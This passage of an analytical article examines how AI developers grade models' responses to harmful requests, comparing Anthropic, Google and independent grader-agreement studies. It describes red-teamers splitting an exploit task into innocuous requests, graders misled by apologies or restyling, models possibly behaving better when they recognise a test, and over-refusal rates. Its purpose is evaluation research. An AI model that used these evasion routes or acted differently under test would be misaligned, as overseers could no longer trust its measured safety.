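This may be partly because the prompt addresses the same kind of detail that the strict grader flags. For example, it instructs the model not to give exact numbers about diet and nutrition if the user seems to have an eating disorder. On single requests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1's rate rose from 95.69% to 99.43%. Anthropic also says the prompt substantially reduces the pattern of refusing a drug question and then giving related detail.

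The added caution raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%, which was still the lowest rate of any model tested on claude.ai.

Many people use Claude through products that other companies build on the API. Those companies usually write their own system prompts, so neither 94.67% nor 99.53% applies to their products. Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards comparable to its own, particularly where users may be in distress. The API figure is best understood as a baseline for a model with no instructions, and the claude.ai figure as the result for one product before its remaining safeguards are applied.

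### Conversations with a simulated user

People who want harmful help do not always ask for it in their first message, so Anthropic's multi-turn tests use a simulated user that tries to gradually steer the model toward a harmful result.

Anthropic's policy experts first specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics. Another model then writes the user's messages according to that specification, and the tested model responds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages in the tests of both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The whole conversation is graded against a rubric written for its risk area, and it passes only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic calls the share of passing conversations the "appropriate response rate".

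This rule is stricter than the scoring in OpenAI's dynamic tests, where one bad message in 20 lowers a conversation's score by only 5 points. Under Anthropic's rule, a model with a 95% chance of handling each message well, independently of the others, would get through a 10-message conversation without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

In the tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 on the API scored 99.30% on single requests but 60% on multi-turn conversations. The gap probably reflects more than conversation length, since the simulated user also applies pressure and the multi-turn rubric may cover more. With the claude.ai prompt, the multi-turn score rose to 94%.

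These scores are also much less precise than the single-turn ones. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 14 points either way for the 60% score. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, it is about the margin that 50 independent conversations would give. Mythos 5 scored 54% with the same margin, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores across risk areas. On the API, Fable 5.1 scored 84% on child safety and 60% on self-harm, but this doesn't mean it is safer with one subject than the other. The self-harm tests assess whether the model responds supportively as well as safely, so a model could presumably fail one by handling a distressed person badly, even if it said nothing about methods of self-harm. In the influence-operations tests, a failure means the model helped with deception. The simulated users also use different tactics,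 some of which are harder to resist. For the same reasons, an average across risk areas would have no clear meaning.

Even within one area, conversations differ between models because Anthropic's tests use a simulated user that follows a specification instead of a script. The simulated user's next message can depend on what the tested model has just written, whereas OpenAI's standard tests fix the earlier turns. Anthropic's approach is closer to how people behave, but the simulated user may be more persistent with one model than with another. Running each scenario several times reduces this source of error.

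#### When partial help counts as harm

The Fable 5.1 card introduces new tests for influence operations, meaning covert efforts to manipulate opinion. Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated 10 conversations from each. In some scenarios, the user wants a network of fake citizens to post on live platforms. In others, the user wants to adapt a government's messages for a new audience or to profile dissidents. The user reveals the deception gradually, and many requests look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing copy.

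Anthropic's grading criteria treat partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model stops before completing the request. This rule suits influence operations because they consist largely of tasks that are legitimate on their own. For example, editing a post for clarity is harmless unless it is clear that someone will publish the post under 50 fake identities.

The rule also creates a timing problem. Suppose a model edits three posts, learns in the fourth message that the accounts are fake, and refuses to continue. It has given partial help, but a careful person might have done the same before learning this. The rubric needs a standard for whether the model should have asked about the accounts earlier. Anthropic evidently cares about this, since it noted as an improvement that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. The published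 criteria for the new tests do not specify when the help starts to count.

#### Harm that no single conversation contains

A rubric for a whole conversation still can't detect harm that a user has split across several conversations. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in one, the model had identified and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that were each allowed, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal.

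Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but a less capable model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. A grader applying the policy to each response would have been right to pass them, yet the testers still ended up with a working exploit, which the policy is meant to prevent.

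#### Whether the model recognizes the test

Simulated users also raise the question of whether the tested model behaves as it would with a real person. Anthropic studies this in a separate set of tests, its automated behavioural audit, by examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these signs were connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changes as a result.

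The audit and the harmful-request test are different, so the 43% shouldn't be transferred from one to the other. But if a model becomes more careful when it suspects that the user is simulated, the measured rate would be too favourable even with a perfectly accurate grader.

### Requests to agents

For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic again counts refusals. It uses 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors someone without consent, and 61 prompts for sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. It runs each prompt 10 times with the standard tools and the Claude Code system prompt. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and succeeded at 98.4% of the permitted ones, compared with 83.6% and 99.7% for Opus 5.

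The 90.3% refusal rate doesn't measure how many responses were harmless. An agent that accepts a malicious request but writes code that doesn't work has not refused, though it may not have helped either. The 610 results for malicious requests also come from only 61 prompts, each run 10 times. They provide less information than results from 610 different prompts would, because a model that misunderstands a prompt may do so in all 10 runs.

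### What expert review can correct

After the automated tests, Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts from each domain to describe how the new model's behaviour differs from an earlier model's. They compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5 and found the two similar in most areas.

The experts' reading adds information that a pass rate leaves out, especially how serious the failures were. In the influence-operations tests, the model helped write legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts. Anthropic gives this as an example of the model withholding the most harmful steps. The grader may well have failed the same conversation under the rule on partial help. Both judgements would be defensible, because the experts were describing how much the model helped, while the grader only records whether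 it helped at all.

The experts also found patterns across several subjects. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. In an election test, Fable 5.1 repeatedly refused to build a list of supporters with fabricated identities, but described how to construct one while refusing. Anthropic acknowledged that the description could itself make the task easier.

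Anthropic does not report a multi-turn score for conversations about disordered eating, so the only published evidence is expert review, which, unlike a percentage, can explain why a response was judged harmful. The reviewers noticed that when users described eating too little, the model still tended to calculate calorie figures, usually to persuade them to eat more. Anthropic had described similar behaviour in Opus 5 as well-intentioned but contrary to eating disorder experts' advice not to draw attention to numbers.

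Anthropic does not say that the experts change the grader's verdicts. The drug results suggest that they generally don't, since responses that discouraged drug use still count as failures in the 94.67% figure. The child safety results suggest the same. In some conversations, the model accepted a protective or academic reason for a question and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic judged that this information would not meaningfully help an abuser, because protective literature contains the same level of detail. It reports this judgement alongside the 84% score but gives no adjusted figure.

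Readers can use the expert reviews to interpret the rate but not to correct it, because the cards don't give the number of transcripts the experts read, how they chose them or how often they agreed with the grader. To make a correction possible, the experts would need to label a random sample of responses, including ones that the grader had passed, and Anthropic would need to publish how often the experts and the grader disagreed.

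In their reviews, the experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way of relieving difficult emotions, even while discouraging it. In response, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt before launch that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem. Adjusting the prompt after seeing how the model fails its tests also makes the claude.ai scores somewhat harder to interpret. If Anthropic measures the improvement with the same scenarios, the gain may be larger than it would be with new ones.

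### The unnamed grader

None of the system cards for Claude 4, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 names the model that grades responses to harmful requests. In 2025, Anthropic called it an auto-grader. The Fable 5.1 card refers to "our grading" of single requests and describes grading each conversation against a rubric, but does not specify who or what applies the rubric. The tests are so large that the grader is very likely automatic, but the card does not establish whether it is a Claude model or a classifier trained for the purpose.

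Anthropic is more specific about other parts of its testing. It names Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user. It says that "a Claude grader" scores responses in its test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints, but it doesn't say which version. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's card was Claude evaluating Claude. Claude plausibly grades responses to harmful requests too, but Anthropic neither confirms this nor rules it out in its published descriptions.

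## How does Google score policy violations in Gemini?

For the Gemini 3 series, Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, runs an automated evaluation on each new model and on a named earlier one. Its model cards give only the difference between the two results, not a harmful compliance rate for either model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, lists a text-to-text safety result of "+0.10% (non-egregious)" compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The two models evidently scored almost the same, but the figure doesn't show how often either broke Google's policies.

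The card reports five tests. Three measure violations of Google's safety policies, one each for text prompts, multilingual prompts, and images. The fourth assesses the tone of the model's refusals, and the fifth uses borderline prompts to measure unjustified refusals, Google's term for over-refusal. Google notes that it ran other tests during development and that the reported results come from automated rather than human evaluation.

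Google does not name the grader in this card, include its rubric or say whether it is a general model or a trained classifier. It refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the evaluation approach and the safety policies. Later cards also refer readers to earlier ones. For the method, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which refers to the card for 3.6 Flash, which in turn refers to the one for 3.5 Flash.

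### What "+0.10%" means

A plus sign could mean better safety or more violations. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google describes the scores as increases or decreases "in performance", which suggests a plus is good. A footnote confirms this for tone, but no footnote defines the sign for the safety tests. Google also marks improvements in green and regressions in red, which helps only readers who see the table in colour.

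Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a card from July, is clearer because it labels each safety result "Lower is better". The same reading fits the older cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports changes of −3.9% for text and −2.6% across languages, and Google concludes that the model outperformed its predecessor on safety. Google would also have had no reason to call +0.10% "non-egregious" if it were an improvement. The evaluation therefore almost certainly found slightly more violations in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in Gemini 3.0 Pro.

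The scores are changes in percentage points, although the percentage sign could also be read as a relative change. Google calls them "absolute" percentage changes, and in July it labelled the column as percentage points. If the earlier model had broken policy in 5% of its responses, an increase of 0.10% would therefore bring the rate to 5.10%, whereas a relative increase of 0.10% would bring it to 5.005%.

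Read this way, the results don't fully support Google's summary that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone. Violations rose by 0.10 points with text prompts and 0.11 points across languages, but fell by 0.33 points in the image test. The simple average of the three changes is a fall of 0.04 points, which is practically no change.

The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and five models from Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. All changes are in percentage points, and lower is better in every column. An asterisk marks a change that Google labelled non-egregious.

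| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1* | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3.0 Pro | +0.10* | +0.11* | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8* |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

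Google's descriptions of these changes are not very consistent. It wrote that 3.6 Flash outperformed its predecessor when the violation rate for text fell by 1.35 points, but that 3.7 Flash performed "similarly" when the rate rose by 1.17 points a month later. It described the 5.4-point increase for 3.8 Flash in other languages as a slight regression.

### The missing base rate

Google would report a change of +0.10% if the share of responses that break policy rose from 0.1% in an earlier model to 0.2% in its successor, and also if it rose from 10% to 10.1%. The violation rate doubles in the first case and barely rises in the second, but the second pair of models is far less safe.

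The differences between models set minimums for some rates, because a rate can't fall below zero. 3.6 Flash improved on 3.5 Flash by 5.45 points across languages, so 3.5 Flash must have had a rate of at least 5.45% on that test. 3.8 Flash did 5.4 points worse than 3.7 Flash, so its rate must be at least 5.4%. The largest change in the table is 3 Flash's 10.4-point fall in unjustified refusals from 2.5 Flash, so the grader must have flagged more than a tenth of 2.5 Flash's responses to the borderline prompts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same reasoning shows only that the rate with text prompts is at least 0.1%. These minimums apply to what the grader flagged, which may include false alarms, and the prompts may be much harder than ordinary use.

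A reader also can't tell whether a change as small as 0.10 points is real. Google says it expects some variation in these results, but the 3.1 Pro card gives no margins of error or numbers of prompts. If both models had true violation rates of about 2%, and Google tested each on a separate set of 10,000 prompts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 0.4 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 0.10 points would take about 150,000 prompts per model. Google may well test both models on the same prompts, which could considerably reduce the number needed.

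A small difference can also hide larger changes in behaviour. If, over 10,000 prompts, a new model breaks policy on 60 that the old model handled safely but fixes 50 of the old model's failures, the net change is again +0.10 points. The change would be the same even if all 60 new failures concerned self-harm and all 50 improvements concerned mild insults.

There are reasonable arguments for reporting differences. A developer that already has a model in use needs to know whether the replacement is worse, and the difference shows this directly. The difference can also be more reliable than either rate. If a grader wrongly flags about 3% of acceptable responses from both models, both rates will be too high by nearly 3 points, but most of the error will cancel out when Google subtracts one from the other. The errors won't cancel this way if the grader makes more mistakes with one model's style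 of writing than with the other's. Google could keep all these advantages and still publish both rates alongside the difference.

Without absolute rates, readers can miss a gradual change. Unjustified refusals increased in each of the last four models in the table, by about 3 points in total, while Google described them as low every time. The total is only a rough guide, since Google revises its evaluations and warns against comparing results across model cards. An absolute rate would at least show what Google means by "low".

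### Egregious and non-egregious violations

Google's automated evaluation flags responses, and people then review the flagged content for "egregious or dangerous material". In the 3.1 Pro card, Google reports that this manual review "confirmed losses were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". Google doesn't define "losses", which probably means responses on which the new model did worse than the old one, but could mean every response that the grader flagged.

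Google also doesn't define "egregious" in the cards for 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Going by the everyday meaning, working instructions for a bomb would be egregious and a crude joke would not. The doctor's note discussed earlier would presumably count as non-egregious even if it violated the policy, so the "non-egregious" label doesn't mean that a response was acceptable. The label adds information about severity, which OpenAI's safe completion rate and Anthropic's harmless response rate leave out.

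However, Google applies the "non-egregious" label to the overall change and not to individual responses, which makes it hard to interpret. For 3.5 Flash, Google applies it to an increase in unjustified refusals. It is unclear what an egregious refusal would be, although the test also requires the model to remain safe, so some of the failures may have been harmful responses. Google doesn't use the label in the tables for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, even for the 5.4-point increase.

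Google's summary of the manual review also combines false positives with violations that were not egregious. Suppose reviewers read 200 flagged responses and find 150 false positives, 45 mild violations and 5 egregious ones. Now suppose they instead find 5 false positives, 190 mild violations and 5 egregious ones. In both cases, 97.5% of the responses are "either a) false positives or b) not egregious". But the model broke policy 50 times in the first case and 195 times in the second, so the grader's precision would be 25% in the first and 97.5% in the second. Separate counts would let readers estimate that precision.

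The word "overwhelmingly" also means that some losses may have been both real and egregious. Google doesn't say how many there were or what it did about them. It uses the same sentence in the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, even though the results differ, so readers can't tell from it whether the reviewers found more serious problems in one model than in another.

As with OpenAI's manual checks, reviewing flagged content can correct false positives but not false negatives. Google says it refines its evaluations to reduce both kinds of error, but it doesn't publish a rate for either.

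### Human red teaming and child safety

Google also uses red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses from the models. These testers can try approaches that a prompt set doesn't contain. They are specialists outside the team that develops the model, and according to the 3.6 Flash card, they work in Google's Trust & Safety organization. They pass their high-level findings to the developers. Their separation from the development team matters because the developers have an interest in a good result.

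For child safety, each model has to meet launch thresholds set by Google's expert teams. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the three later Flash models met them. The table compares models with their predecessors, but being no worse than a predecessor isn't enough to meet a threshold unless Google defines the threshold that way. Google publishes neither the thresholds nor the models' scores, so readers can't tell what a model had to do to pass or by how much it passed.

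Google reports that red teaming on its content policies in general found Gemini 3.1 Pro about as safe as 3.0 Pro. For 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, it reports "similar or improved" safety compared with the previous model. In these later tests, the red teams also looked for problems outside Google's strict policies and found no egregious concerns.

The red teams found 3.8 Flash at least about as safe as 3.7 Flash, but the automated evaluation showed 5.4 points more violations across languages. The red teams may have worked mostly in English, or the additional violations may have been too mild to affect their judgement. The grader may also have raised more false alarms for 3.8 Flash than for 3.7 Flash, in which case the model may not have become less safe. Google DeepMind doesn't discuss the discrepancy, though comparing human and automated verdicts on the same responses would be most useful in cases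 like this.

Google uses human evaluation elsewhere in its testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists both automated and human evaluations among those done during and after training. In a February responsibility report, Google (2025) mentioned AI-assisted evaluations alongside internal and external red teaming. But the five results in each Gemini 3 table come only from automated evaluations.

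### Longer reports and Gemini 4 Argon

Critics have complained before about how little Google discloses. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a model card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, considered the safety information in the six-page card that followed "meager". Google replied that a more detailed technical report would come later, and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) it promised one for each model family. Google DeepMind's later technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the models as "substantially better at providing safe responses", which is again a comparison.

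The 3.1 Pro card fits on nine pages, including its assessment of severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the model released in October 2026, has more than 90. Its chapters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with sections on testing by outside organizations. Another section explains how Google evaluates the severity of jailbreaks and the model's resistance to them.

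Google has therefore greatly expanded what it discloses about severe risks. The ordinary policy violations in the Gemini 3 tables are a different subject, and no heading in the first 90 pages refers to them. This expansion is not evidence that Google has changed the grader for those violations or started to publish absolute rates. Argon also has a separate model card, dated October 13 in Google DeepMind's online list *Model cards*.

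### ShieldGemma

Google has published ShieldGemma, a set of safety classifiers built on Gemma, its family of models with downloadable weights. The first version estimates the probability that the text of a user's prompt or a model's response breaks a stated policy. ShieldGemma 2 does the same for images. Developers can use the classifiers to filter the inputs and outputs of their own products. They could also use the text version as a grader by choosing a probability above which a response counts as a violation.

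Google doesn't mention ShieldGemma in the model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash. It may use a related classifier internally, but as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, readers can't assume that the unnamed grader that produced the scores has the same accuracy as the published classifier.

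## How often do graders agree with human raters, and where do they differ?

In the safety reports described so far, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say how often their graders agree with people about harmful requests. Independent researchers have tested other graders and found agreement ranging from little better than chance to almost perfect. Much of this variation comes from which responses the researchers picked and what they asked people to decide, so a score from one study doesn't reliably predict agreement for a different grader or prompt set.

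### What the developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have checked some graders that do other jobs. OpenAI's figure of 75% agreement, mentioned earlier, is for a grader that checks facts. The Fable 5.1 card includes ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can attack software through a particular flaw. A model judges whether the agent used that flaw. Anthropic says this judge was validated against attacks that experts had audited, but doesn't give the result. Neither task is much like deciding whether advice about drugs or self-harm breaks a policy.

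OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5 for conversations about severe mental health symptoms, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI also reports scores from an automated grader, but not how often that grader agreed with the clinicians.

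| Subject | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Grader: compliant responses, previous GPT-5 | Grader: compliant responses, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

By the grader's scores, failures fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, and each reduction is larger than the corresponding one the clinicians found. But the clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the grader's scores compare it with the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also doesn't say that both sets of results came from the same conversations. The larger reductions therefore don't show that the grader was more lenient than the clinicians. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the grader's verdict with the clinicians' verdict on each response.

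The clinicians' 71% to 77% is raw agreement, some of which would arise by chance. If they considered half of the responses undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't report the proportion considered undesirable, which is needed to calculate kappa.

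### What independent studies have found

Several recent studies found high agreement between model graders and human raters. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade five models' answers to requests involving physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested jailbreaks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi and had native speakers check the grader. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade AI assistants that respond to first-person images on whether they refused unsafe requests and whether they understood the danger.

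Other results are less reassuring. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated grader with two safety experts. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade simulated counselling sessions, then checked its grades against those of two experts in the field. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 models which of two responses was safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four open graders, including Meta's Llama Guard 3, on the output of jailbroken models.

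| Study | Human labels | Agreement between grader and people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One annotator, 185 responses | Kappa 0.86 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Two native speakers per response | Kappa 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *Safety for Whom?* | Majority of three, 225 responses | 80.0% to 96.4%, depending on the dimension |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Two experts, 270 responses | 86.7% |
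| Lee and colleagues | Two experts | 77.9% to 86.8%; kappa 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Majority of three, 2,303 pairs | 62% to 71% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 2,746 responses, half of them harmful | Slightly above 50% on average |

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* understates its grader's error rates because it divides both kinds of error by all 270 responses, harmful and acceptable. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, based on 26 missed violations, and concludes that the grader misses one violation in ten. But the study's other figures imply that the human raters found about 194 harmful responses, so the grader missed roughly 13% of them. The reported false positive rate is 3.7%, but the grader wrongly flagged 10 of about 76 acceptable responses, which is also 13%. Sensitivity and specificity were therefore both about 87%, and kappa works out at roughly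 0.69, the same as the agreement between the two experts.

### Why the figures vary so much

Choosing the safer of two responses is a different task from passing or failing a single response. Suppose two models both refuse to explain a suicide method, and one adds a helpline number. Both pass a policy test, but a person may reasonably prefer one, call them equal or care more about tone. Agreement of 62% to 71% on such comparisons is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among "A", "B" and "tie", but it doesn't mean that the same graders would get 29% to 38% of pass-or-fail verdicts wrong. Comparisons also can't reveal that a grader is too lenient with everything, because it may still rank the responses correctly.

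The proportion of harmful responses in the sample matters most for kappa. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 87%, like the one just described, would have a kappa of 0.74 on a sample that is half harmful. If only 5% of the responses were harmful, its kappa would fall to 0.35, even though it would recognize each kind of response just as well as before. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included extra unsafe responses in the sample that people labelled. This was a sensible way to get enough of them to study, but the resulting kappa of 0.86 doesn't estimate what kappa would be on a prompt set that a model handles safely 95% of the time.

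An extreme mixture also explains why Lee and colleagues found agreement of up to 86.8% but a kappa below 0.4. Both figures can be correct only if chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 64% to 80%. Their system searches for conversations that end badly, and the grader found a clinically significant failure in more than 91% of cases for every model tested. They call the agreement strong, which is fair for the percentage but not for kappa.

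The near-chance result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes from an unusually difficult sample. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and kept only the responses that another grader, StrongREJECT's, had marked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but its counts and its description of the scores fit 22%.) The main test used a balanced subset of this collection. The filtering had removed the refusals that are easy to grade. Many refusals remained, but they were ones that StrongREJECT's grader had wrongly marked harmful.

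The result therefore underestimates how well graders perform on a developer's whole prompt set. It is more relevant to jailbreak research, where some attacks generate up to 10,000 versions of a prompt and select the output that a grader scores as most harmful. This process also selects outputs that the grader wrongly scores as harmful. One of the attacks uses the grader's score to improve the prompt, so it can end up producing harmless text that gets a high harm score.

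Agreement is also easier to achieve when people and graders follow the same instructions. *IndicSafeEval* gave its annotators the grader's own policy and scoring guidelines. Its high kappa is good evidence that the grader applied those guidelines as people would, but not that the guidelines capture what is dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* used human labels to choose the harm threshold for the grader's yes-or-no verdicts on whether an assistant understood the danger. The grader judged that assistants understood the danger in 62.7% of cases with the threshold at 3 and 56.9% with it at 4, compared with 66.2% for the human raters. The paper chose 3 and then reported agreement on what appear to be the same 225 responses, which would make the grader look slightly better than it would on new ones.

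Some kinds of harm are also easier for graders to detect. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the 26 violations that the grader missed were subtle. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they measured whether each grader was consistent with itself and with the others. They found more consistency on requests about violence, crime and self-harm than on requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Inconsistency is a sign of error even without human labels, because when a grader gives different verdicts on two versions of a response that mean the same thing, at least one verdict must be wrong.

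On the violence and crime set, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched across English and five other languages 95% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. On regulated advice, they matched 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. The researchers also produced ten English versions of each advice response, for example by making it more formal, moving its conclusion to the start or shortening it. After correction for chance, the graders' verdicts on refusal were moderately consistent across versions, but their verdicts on safety were considerably less consistent.

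The graders also disagreed about whether the requests were safe. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of the advice requests safe, while Gemma 3 labelled only 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use. Neither set of labels is obviously wrong, because asking how to invest a pension is harmless but can lead to a damaging answer.

### Errors that recur

#### Apologies, order and length

An opening apology can lead a grader to rate a response as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a model that says it can't help and then writes the requested posts claiming that chemtrails are real. The earlier example from their study compared a response with a copy of itself, but they also ran a more realistic test, in which graders compared two models and the researchers added an apology to every response from one of them. This raised that model's share of wins by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the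 11 graders. With Command R, a Cohere model, as the grader, the share fell by 8 points.

The order of the two responses mattered more. Swapping them changed the results by up to 29 points, and Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured whichever came second. The rates that developers publish for harmful requests come from tests that grade one response at a time, so this error doesn't affect them.

Length affected graders less than researchers often assume. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made responses longer without changing their meaning, no grader's result moved by more than 2.5 points. Earlier studies had found that graders preferred long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information. Adding invented citations lowered a model's share of wins by up to 8 points.

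High agreement with people doesn't rule out these errors. If 80% of the safe responses in a test contain an apology, a grader can often match human ratings just by checking for apologies. It will misjudge responses that apologise but help anyway, or that decline without apologising. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the graders closest to human judgement were not necessarily the least sensitive to such features. Combining several graders in a panel improved agreement with people and reduced this sensitivity, but didn't eliminate it.

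The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Graders trained specifically for this task have a related weakness. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four of them, including ShieldGemma and WildGuard, on 300 examples and on restyled versions of the same material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites it as evidence that minor style changes can substantially increase the share of harmful responses that a grader misses.

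#### Refusals followed by detail

When a response refuses and then continues, a grader can give too much weight to the refusal and miss the chemtrail posts. It can also react to any practical detail and fail responses that a doctor might approve of. Anthropic's strict grading of drug questions makes this second mistake more likely.

Whether a grader's verdict on partial help is a mistake depends on the standard. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters used a five-level scale. A response that seemed to engage but avoided real help got a 2 and counted as harmless. One that gave some relevant information among disclaimers got a 3 and counted as harmful. Much of the disagreement over partial help would fall at this boundary, where a one-point difference changes the verdict.

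#### Useless answers

Early jailbreak research often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so graders marked vague or incorrect answers as harmful even when they would help nobody. Souly and colleagues released the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024 to address these "empty" jailbreaks. Its grader considers whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier studies that found that many apparently successful attacks produce invented or useless instructions, and that graders respond more to malicious language than to real harmful knowledge. Some models deliberately give false answers that sound dangerous. In *RASET* (2026), graders with little or no check on quality counted garbled text as harmful, while the grader with the strictest check missed harmful answers that lacked full detail.

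In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters rejected 78% of the "harmful" verdicts that StrongREJECT's trained grader gave in the collected sample. The labelling rules counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the result was useless, such as malicious code that would not run, so the rejected verdicts were for responses in which the model had refused, deflected or avoided giving direct help. Raters would have rejected still more verdicts if the rules had required the code to work.

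This difference in definitions makes it hard to combine the studies. If a model tries to write a virus and fails, a grader that marks the response harmful is correct by the standard of *A Coin Flip for Safety* but wrong by StrongREJECT's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their metrics refer to disallowed content and facilitating harm, but neither makes clear whether a failed attempt counts.

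#### Other languages

The evidence on languages is fairly encouraging when the grader is a strong general model. Zhou and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 for harmful compliance in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixes the two. They consider the grader stable across languages. But the Chinese and mixed samples had only 55 responses each, so one changed verdict would move kappa by about 0.04, and the samples are too small to tell whether the decline is real. The kappas above 0.8 in *IndicSafeEval* support their view for jailbreak responses in three Indian languages.

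Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that even on violence and crime, GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts matched across languages only 85% of the time, with an alpha of 0.50. Google Translate produced the other language versions, so some of the inconsistency may come from the translation rather than the grader. A developer that tests in several languages, as Anthropic does, would need human labels in each to know whether its grader works equally well in all of them.

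#### The same total from different verdicts

Two graders can report nearly the same rate without agreeing on which responses are harmful. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 250 responses that Claude had already graded. One model marked 21 as unsafe and the other 19, and their verdicts matched 95.2% of the time. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that their main results don't depend on one grader. But the figures imply that both models marked only 14 of the same responses as unsafe, out of 26 that at least one of them did. A developer could use either grader to measure the overall rate, but would get quite different sets of responses from them if it wanted to study the failures.

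### When people disagree

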